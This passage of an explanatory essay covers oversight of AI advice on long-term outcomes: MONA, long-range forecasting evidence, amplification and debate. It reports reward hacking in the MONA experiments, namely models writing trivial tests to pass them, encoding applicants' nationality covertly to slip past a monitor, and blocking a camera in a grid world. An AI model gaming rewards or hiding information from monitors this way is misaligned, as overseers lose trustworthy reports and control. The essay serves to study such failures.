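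The ceiling applies to judging proposals more than to finding them. An AI could search thousands of possible programmes and bring the panel one that no member would have thought of but that all recognise as good. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and Christiano argued in discussion with readers that an overseer who rewards only what it understands gives these up. People partly get around this by relying on experience. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone explained how. The panel has much less experience of this kind with effects that take twenty years.

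Human judgment is also slow and expensive compared with an AI's. If judging an action costs ten times as much as producing it, developers will want people to judge fewer than one action in ten and have the AI learn from the others more cheaply. One reader doubted that so few judgments would contain enough information about what the overseer wants.

Christiano proposes to overcome this limit with amplification, in which overseers reason with the help of AI assistants. This works only to the extent that people can recognise good reasoning quickly.

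### Estimates that outcomes correct, and estimates that they don't

Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses stand-ins for rewards that haven't arrived yet. A Go program may have to play 200 moves before it learns whether it has won. To learn from single moves, it estimates the value $V(s)$ of each position $s$, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. After each move it compares this estimate with the reward $r$ it has just received plus its estimate for the new position $s'$, and shifts the old estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

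$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

If the program estimates a 60% chance of winning before a move and 55% after it, it lowers the first estimate a little. This only brings one guess closer to another. When the game ends, however, the program can correct its last estimate toward the actual result, which is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. Over many games, this correction spreads back from the last positions to the first.

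The panel's expectations play the same role as $V$, but training never includes a final outcome like the end of a Go game. Without one, estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose the estimate for every research programme is 90% every year until 2045. Each year's figure agrees with the next, so the update changes nothing, even if every programme is going to fail. In Go, the result of the game would expose the error within minutes. By 2045, the agency's AI would have been out of use for years, so its training has to treat the panel's estimate as the final standard.

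### MONA

Christiano turned to the overseer's expectations because outcomes come too late. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind team (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later proposed using them even when outcomes are available in time. The team was worried about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it, and especially about hacks that need several steps, none of which earns the high reward alone. For example, an AI might first weaken a test and then pass it. Overseers can miss such a plan because each step may look harmless, and because a long series of steps can lead to situations that no human understands.

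The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In training, the AI works through a whole task as usual. Each step gets a reward $r^I$ for its immediate result and an approval $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training program then cuts the record of the task into single steps and treats each one as if it were a complete task. A high reward at step two therefore can't make the choice at step one more likely. Where ordinary reinforcement learning increases the sum of all rewards from step $i$ onwards,

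$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

(with $\gamma$ a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight), MONA increases only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Suppose the agency's AI first writes the milestones that a research programme must meet and then draws up the plan for meeting them. The panel rates demanding milestones 0.8 and fairly easy ones 0.7. A plan can meet half of the demanding milestones, for a second reward of 0.5, or all of the easy ones, for 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the sum of both rewards, which is 1.3 for demanding milestones and 1.7 for easy ones, so the AI learns to write easy ones. MONA trains the milestone-writing step on the panel's rating alone, so the AI learns to write demanding ones. This works even if the panel doesn't notice the trick, as long as it rates the easy milestones slightly lower.

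Many chatbots are already trained in roughly this way. Human raters score one reply at a time, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. MONA extends this approach to systems that act over many steps.

### The experiments

In the programming experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A perfect grade for the tests counted only a tenth as much as passing all of them, so ordinary reinforcement learning gave the model a strong incentive to write easy tests. The model was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer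 so that training could improve it.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on independent tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the independent tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, and the researchers repeated the training ten times for each method.

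The second environment was about loans. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application on the basis of the summary alone. Another model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

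$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit, and MONA reached about 0.4. Penalties were close to zero under both methods, so the ordinary model must have been passing on the nationality in a form the monitor missed. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. In one example, the summary for a Welsh teacher described her finances as sound, while the summary for an English teacher with identical finances emphasized how little money she had left over.

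A few months later the team discovered that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign in one run, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality openly. The model still hid the nationality, and the results were almost identical. The team suspects that earlier safety training had taught the model to avoid mentioning nationality, so a hidden code was easier to learn than an open statement. This weakens the experiment as evidence that monitoring causes an AI to conceal things, but it doesn't affect the contrast between MONA and ordinary training.

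Language models were too hard to train over many steps, so for longer tasks the researchers used a toy world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes in, loses 0.01 for each move, and has at most 50 moves. A camera ends the game when it sees a box fall in. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. To set the approval, the researchers first computed a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that pushes in only one box, and then rated each position by how well this policy would do from there. Blocking the camera gets no special approval, because this policy would still push in only one box.

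An agent that optimised one move at a time behaved as intended. As the researchers increased the number of moves it optimised over, the agent began to block the camera from some starting positions and eventually from nearly all. When they added random errors to the approval, an agent that optimised one move at a time often failed at the task, but one that optimised over a moderate number of moves still performed well without hacking.

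The team repeated the experiment with a neural network and a standard training algorithm. Ordinary training led to hacking in two runs out of three. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from data the team released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and did what they wanted in 99.9%. MONA training also eliminated hacking in an agent that had always hacked.

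None of these experiments used a human overseer, and none ran longer than 50 moves. They are good evidence about what training does with an overseer's foresight, but they provide no evidence about how good a person's foresight is over twenty years. The researchers could tell good behaviour from bad only because they had independent tests or had built the environments themselves, and the agency has nothing comparable for 2046.

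### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Unlike Christiano's formula, MONA requires the overseer to approve a step based on how useful it looks in advance, not on what followed from it. To see why this matters, the researchers changed the source of approval in the loan experiment. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. Hacking returned, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. The model soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without being trained to.

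Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help. This rules out every plan the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the AI, which is how approval worked in the main experiments with language models. An overseer could also pay a research team or a prediction market for a better prediction. But traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect the decision to score well, and bid the price up without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still. If the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the AI for it, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

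This conflicts with Christiano's advice to show the overseer early results. If the agency's panel sees the pilot study before it scores the recommendation, the AI has a reason to favour programmes whose pilots will look good, which aren't necessarily the ones that will help patients in 2046. If the panel doesn't see the pilot, the reward it gives reflects no new facts. A reasonable compromise might be to show the panel early results that the AI has little power to influence, such as the death rate in a trial run by an outside hospital, rather than a measure of success that the AI had suggested.

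### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on outcomes, because it isn't optimising the total. The researchers give the example of the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think AlphaGo could hardly have learned the move through MONA, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance.

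Daniel Filan, who interviewed co-author David Lindner in June 2025, thought the example less damaging than it seems. Commentators found the move strange but soon began to see its point, and Lee thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it. Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a program as strong as a good amateur to give the approval, and seeing how far the trained program surpasses the one that approves its moves. Lindner liked the idea. He expects MONA to produce systems well above human level in some areas, because people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. He said he often reads research proposals that he thinks are excellent but would never have come up with.

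The paper also proves a theorem in MONA's favour. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would actually collect by taking over after it. Then MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one, and it is perfect if the expert is. This guarantee offers a way past the overseer's ceiling only when the approval is exactly right about what the expert would achieve, and the agency's panel has to guess. If the panel puts the immune programme's chances at 2% when they are really 10%, the guarantee no longer applies.

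Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward either. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that considers only the first step correctly takes the upper path. One that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, and one that considers all three takes the upper path again. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent may occasionally take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself. The researchers think this is unlikely and much less dangerous than having an agent search for hacks, but Lindner told Filan that they had found no assumptions they were happy with that would give MONA a strong guarantee.

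Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test, or a reply that flatters the user. An AI can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. It may also pursue a hack for reasons unrelated to the rewards in this training. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that people can judge it and the AI can't do serious harm within it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring was enough.

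MONA does not prevent failures within a single step, which is a problem for the agency because its AI gives one recommendation that commits money to a programme for twenty years. A recommendation that only looks good to the panel would be such a failure. MONA would help if the AI also helped run the programme, collect the data or set the milestones. For the recommendation itself, the agency still depends on the panel's expectations, with all their errors.

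### Later criticism and a partial replication

Filan questioned whether the programming experiment shows as much as it seems to. If the grader rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not favour either. Lindner agreed that this could happen and said the team had not tried such a grader. He thinks the grader they used also slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions didn't mention them. He considers this bias realistic, since a human grader would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. Even so, the result depends on the overseer having a slight preference for the desired behaviour.

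A second criticism, which builds on an earlier argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that the panel may foresee that a step will lead to a high reward but not that the AI will get the reward by cheating. The panel would disapprove if it foresaw the cheating too. It would have no special reason to approve if it didn't foresee the reward. For example, it might correctly predict that a programme will report huge gains in healthy life by 2046, but not that the gains will come from enrolling only healthy volunteers. Lindner thinks such cases are rare when a person imagines step by step how events will unfold, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce them. Long-run forecasts seem especially prone to this problem, because people often expect a result without being able to picture the twenty years that lead to it.

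The Camera Dropbox experiment also used an easy kind of error, random noise added to the approval, and Lindner was surprised by how little harm it did. Human errors are usually systematic. A panel that underrates slow research will do so every time, and training will teach the AI to underrate it too. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could be more of a problem, and said the team had hoped to demonstrate the method realistically but hadn't managed to.

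Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a somewhat more realistic version. He trained two simple models on examples of play, one to predict good behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In his best run the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games.

That looks safe but not very useful, and it may not be safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate may only mean that it had not yet learned to do much. He also took the figures for the original comparison from the released data rather than rerunning it at full length. Training an agent with learned approval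 for as long as the original team did would show whether it becomes competent, starts to block the camera, or both.

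## How good is human judgment about the long run, and can AI assistance improve it?

An AI trained on a panel's expectations will give advice about 2046 that is roughly as good as those expectations. Researchers know little about how good such expectations are, because to score a twenty-year forecast they must either wait twenty years or find one that somebody wrote down twenty years ago.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

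In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts that had looked at least ten years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder with a practical interest in long-range forecasting because its grants may take decades to pay off. His main finding, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was that it is hard to learn much from these old forecasts.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. They might have meant one universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of separate vaccines against common diseases. The forecast is wrong on the first reading and arguably right on the last. Other forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them had gaps. For example, a 1967 forecast said there would be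 about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Words like "likely" are too vague to distinguish the two. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but nobody told President Kennedy those odds.

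Even clear forecasts with probabilities need a baseline for comparison, such as a simple extension of past trends, because a good score may otherwise only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser seldom found such a baseline, or any sign that the forecasters had expected anyone to check their work.

He commissioned a new study with a target of at least 400 scored forecasts, but it also had problems. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, it scored a 1975 forecast of the antennas the deep-space stations would have in 1985 as 13 years off, because the stations had had those antennas since 1972.

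Vague forecasts can still be scored if the forecaster names judges in advance. The agency could ask its AI for the probability that five named physicians will agree in 2046 that the immune programme "substantially helped patients". But that is partly a forecast about the physicians, who may die before then or change their minds about what counts as substantial.

### Forecasts over 25 years

People who claim that expert predictions are little better than chance beyond about five years usually cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied such predictions since the 1980s. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. In a later Tetlock project, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before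 a question closed as four months before, although ordinary forecasters were close to chance at a year.

Neither result goes much beyond five years, but Tetlock had also asked some of his experts about the next 25. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored those forecasts, the last of which could not be resolved until 2022. Thirteen experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions over the same periods.

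The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" rows show the scores of a hypothetical forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
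| Nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People had some foresight over 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within that time and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters, also well educated, gave 52% and 13%. On borders, being a specialist made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

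A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses AUC to measure how well forecasters ranked the cases. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Specialists on nuclear weapons scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs certain technology, money and a government that wants one, and a specialist can learn to look for these. Borders change for many reasons specific to each place. If he is right, expertise should help most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone.

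If Treisman is right, the agency's panel should judge the blood-pressure programme better than the immune-ageing one, because doctors have seen many blood-pressure drugs succeed or fail, while specialists in immune ageing have had much less to learn from. But nobody has tested whether this pattern holds in medicine.

The study is also small and favours the forecasters, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately chose to ask about things that change slowly. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The statistical comparison of specialists with others rests on 126 pairs of country and horizon, but Pakistan and North Korea account for many of the pairs in which anything happened, so the evidence is weaker than 126 independent cases would be. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps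 of 10%. About 65% of their answers were zero.

The specialists were also lucky in one respect. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while non-specialists put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, their average penalty over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-specialists. We can't tell from this single outcome which group had the better estimate.

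Some of the errors were plain arithmetic. If an event has the same chance $f$ in every period, independently of the others, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A 20% chance in five years therefore becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who began with a five-year probability of at least 10% raised it too little for the longer periods. Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, where Tetlock and colleagues suspect much of the disagreement was random error.

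### The existential-risk tournament

The largest attempt to collect long-range forecasts under controlled conditions ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, and those who did these things well earned money.

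Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

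The two groups differed in more than their knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. People who stay for months to debate these risks may be unusually inclined to take them seriously, in which case the experts' median is less representative of expert opinion in general.

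The format may also explain some of the participants' stubbornness. One participant recalled arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought calls would have worked better than written comments.

Estimates of low probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Wording still matters to the agency, because its choice depends on whether the immune programme's chance of success is nearer 2% or 10%, and part of that difference could come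 from how the question is asked.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been \$4.50 and the experts' \$3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, a small fraction of what either group expected. So the agency can't correct its panel's forecasts by assuming that experts are always too cautious or always too hopeful about new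 technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most individuals and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend.

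This seems to conflict with Tetlock's results, where people comfortably beat a forecast of no change. The results probably differ because little changes in two or three years. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, where predicting more of the same is hard to beat. Over 25 years more things change, so a forecaster who can tell which ones will change has a better chance of beating that prediction.

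The people who were most accurate on the questions resolved by 2025 did not share a view about 2100. Correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate people had agreed, that would have been a reason to trust their view. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and it will then be possible to test whether accuracy over eight years is more informative. For now, the agency could use short-term forecasting records to exclude careless panellists, but hardly to decide which of two careful ones is right about 2046.

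### Can long arguments settle long-run disputes?

The tournament's participants may not have argued for long enough, or with the right people. In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

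In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not been what changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

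The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The Institute estimated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

That looks like a poor result, but evidence can do surprisingly little even when two people agree on what it means. Suppose one member of the agency's panel gives the immune programme a 10% chance of success and another gives it 2%. Both interpret the pilot study as in the earlier example, with encouraging results from 60% of eventual successes and 20% of failures. Their views after the pilot should be:

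| | Before | Encouraging pilot | Disappointing pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 10% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Second member | 2% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8 | 19.2 | 4.3 |

An encouraging pilot would more than double the gap. The first member puts the chance of an encouraging result at 24%, so she should expect an average gap of 7.8 points after the pilot. The second puts the chance at 21% and should expect 7.4 points. The pilot is well worth having because both would learn something about the programme, but neither can expect it to remove much of their disagreement.

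The two groups in the Institute's study gave closer forecasts for a longer period. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. They differed mainly on speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what has usually happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

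The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than members of an ordinary panel. It is also unclear whether reaching agreement would have made them more accurate. Still, capable sceptics barely changed their answer to one long-run question after about two weeks of full-time work. The agency shouldn't expect a longer meeting to resolve a deep disagreement about 2046.

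### Amplification: breaking the question into parts

Christiano's proposal for getting better judgments from people relies on the fact that they can evaluate reasoning about 2046 today. A person can check within minutes or hours whether a piece of reasoning covers the relevant trials, has the right count and addresses the obvious objection. Training can therefore reward good reasoning immediately, which makes reasoning well about the long run a short-term task that people can supervise.

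In amplification, a person who faces a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to give directly the answer that the person reached with help. Copies of the new AI become the assistants for the next round. If $H$ is the person and $X_n$ the assistant after $n$ rounds, training aims for

$$X_{n+1} \approx H \text{ with the help of } X_n$$

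Each round of splitting questions into smaller ones lets the answer draw on more work. If every question splits into ten, three rounds produce a thousand small questions, more than a panel could go through in a week. Each step can still be simple enough for a person to follow.

For the immune programme, some of the parts might look like this:

| Part of the question | What people can check today | What remains a forecast |
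|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment restore immune cells in old mice? | Published experiments, or a new one | Very little |
| How often do treatments that work in mice also work in people? | Records of earlier treatments | Whether this one is typical |
| How many people will be over seventy in 2046? | How many people are over fifty now | Death rates and migration |
| Would another laboratory find the treatment without the grant? | Who is working on it now | Nearly all of it |
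| Will health services pay for it in the 2040s? | What they pay for now | Nearly all of it |

AI assistance would help a lot with the upper rows. An assistant can read every published trial and notice that a panellist has counted one twice. It can also correct the kind of arithmetic error that Tetlock's forecasters made. For example, if a panellist thinks a rival laboratory has a 10% chance of finding the treatment in any five years, the chance over twenty years is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. But the assistant can't look up whether the 10% estimate was right.

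Errors in the remaining forecasts can also compound. Suppose the panel gets its 10% chance of success by multiplying three estimates: a 25% chance that the treatment works in people, a 50% chance that it proves safe enough, and an 80% chance that health services adopt it. If each estimate is a quarter too high, the correct figures are 20%, 40% and 64%, and their product is only 5.1%. Success would bring 100,000 healthy years, so the programme would bring about 5,100 on average instead of 10,000, and the blood-pressure programme, with its 8,000, is the better choice. A person checking the steps might accept all three estimates because each error is modest by itself.

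If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, since some would be too high and others too low, but errors from shared optimism about medical research would not. Splitting the question makes such a bias easier to find, because someone can compare the 25% with the record of earlier treatments, but this works only for parts that have a record.

### Debate: two AI systems before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, which uses competition between AI systems to find the weak step in an argument. Two systems argue for different answers, a person decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so honesty is the best strategy for both systems.

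A debate can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument has ten main claims, each supported by ten smaller claims, each of which is supported by ten more, making a thousand at the lowest level. The opponent attacks one main claim, then one of the claims supporting it, then one at the lowest level, and the judge examines only that last claim. If the opponent reliably picks the weakest point, a successful defence of it is evidence for the whole argument.

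Suppose one system argues for the immune programme by telling the panel that the treatment made old mice respond to vaccines almost as well as young ones. The other replies that the effect disappeared when a second laboratory repeated the experiment. The panel can read both papers and see which system is right. A system that expects this reply has a reason not to rely on the first paper alone.

Later the two systems debate whether health services will pay for the treatment in the 2040s. One points out that governments already pay for vaccines for older people. The other predicts that ageing populations will have strained public budgets by then. Both may be right, and the panel can't look up how much weight each point deserves. It has to choose the story it finds more plausible, so training will reward whichever system is better at telling a plausible story. The debate may still be useful,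 because the panel will have heard the best objections. But the panel's judgment is a human forecast over twenty years, with all the weaknesses of the forecasts described above.

### Experiments with human judges

Experiments suggest that debates between AI systems help human judges when the debaters know something the judges don't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems argue about a story that they could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without training them further, for example by having them draft several arguments and use the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because more persuasive systems might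 have misled them. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, and the debaters could quote the story. In a debate about what will happen by 2046, nobody would know the correct answer, and the debaters would have no record of the outcome to quote.

Judges with strong opinions are a harder test, and a more realistic one for the agency. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked such judges to assess disputed statements about COVID-19. People who heard two AI systems argue were about 10% more accurate than people who consulted a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. The researchers could measure accuracy only because these statements, too, had known answers.

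The best evidence on forecasts concerns AI advice without debate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about future events. Some people could consult a language model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers scored the forecasts once the events had resolved. Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group.

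The bad adviser was about as helpful as the good one. One unusual question had a large effect on this result, and without it the gain was 41% with the good adviser and 29% with the bad one. Even then, an assistant told to give poor advice helped people a lot, possibly because it still supplied facts or made them think for longer. It is therefore risky to infer from better scores that the advice was sound. The questions also resolved soon after the study, so the results are weak evidence about predictions made years ahead.

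Researchers could run a similar experiment on long-run questions by using forecasts made in 1997 that resolved by 2022. Present-day judges would assess the forecasts with the help of two AI systems that know only what people knew in 1997. The judges would have to be unaware of the outcomes, which is difficult for well-known questions such as whether North Korea would build a nuclear bomb. Questions about obscure medical programmes from the 1990s might work better, because few people remember which programmes succeeded and the questions resemble those the agency has to decide.

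### Christiano's doubt, and the case for trying anyway

In his 2020 essay on inaccessible information, Christiano wrote that he did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution by itself, because some knowledge doesn't come in the form of an argument. People sometimes know that a piece of software will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is less stable than another, from intuitions they built by trial and error. The only support they have for these intuitions is that they have usually been right before.

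A large AI system could have intuitions of this kind about medical research. After training on the histories of thousands of programmes, it might correctly predict that the immune programme will fail, based on a combination of small signs that no one has named. Amplification would not produce this knowledge, because people who split the question into parts would not arrive at it. In a debate, the system could state its prediction but not defend it, and an opponent with a tidy argument would win. Judges could normally rely on the system's track record instead, but it has none for twenty-year predictions.

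A reader of the essay described the drawback differently. A system trained by debate works out what would convince a human judge, and one trained by amplification works out what a person would conclude with help. Neither works directly on the question people care about. An AI that pursued some other goal could use everything it knew directly, which would give it an advantage over systems that must first turn their knowledge into something people can follow.

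Even when knowledge does come as an argument, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent knows there must be an error but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system breaks the claim into parts, and the other assigns each part a probability instead of having to locate the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

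The agency's comparison isn't very stable. The panel estimates that the immune programme has a 10% chance of success, and the programme is the better choice only if that chance is above 8%. A proof that depends on stability therefore offers little protection here. It would offer more if the agency were comparing the immune programme with one worth only 500 healthy years.

One can defend amplification and debate without claiming that they reach everything a model knows. Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete approach to develop further. It deals with several other differences between people and AI systems, such as speed, experience and the amount of material they can read. He thought the remaining problem was not specific to amplification, since he knew of no approach that made much progress on it. He also described his argument as informal and thought there was a reasonable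 chance that somebody would find a way around it.

Another reply came from a reviewer of the essay, who often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time. This assumes that human reasoning stays sound when people reason for far longer than anyone has tried. If it does, AI systems may well reason reliably over long periods too, and the main danger would be that they use this ability to pursue the wrong goals. The Institute's eight-week collaboration is some evidence against the assumption, because estimates of 0.12% and 20% can't both be close to what the same evidence supports. But eight weeks is much shorter than the period the reviewer has in mind, and the participants had no AI systems to check their arithmetic, search the literature or look for the weakest step in their arguments.

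## What changes when an AI predicts people's judgments instead of outcomes?

The agency can check a forecast of what its own panel will say next month, whereas it can't check a forecast about 2046 this year. It asks the AI today what chance of success the panel will give the immune programme, then compares the AI's number with the panel's once the panel has met. This cuts the wait from twenty years to a month, so a developer with five years has time for sixty rounds of training instead of none.

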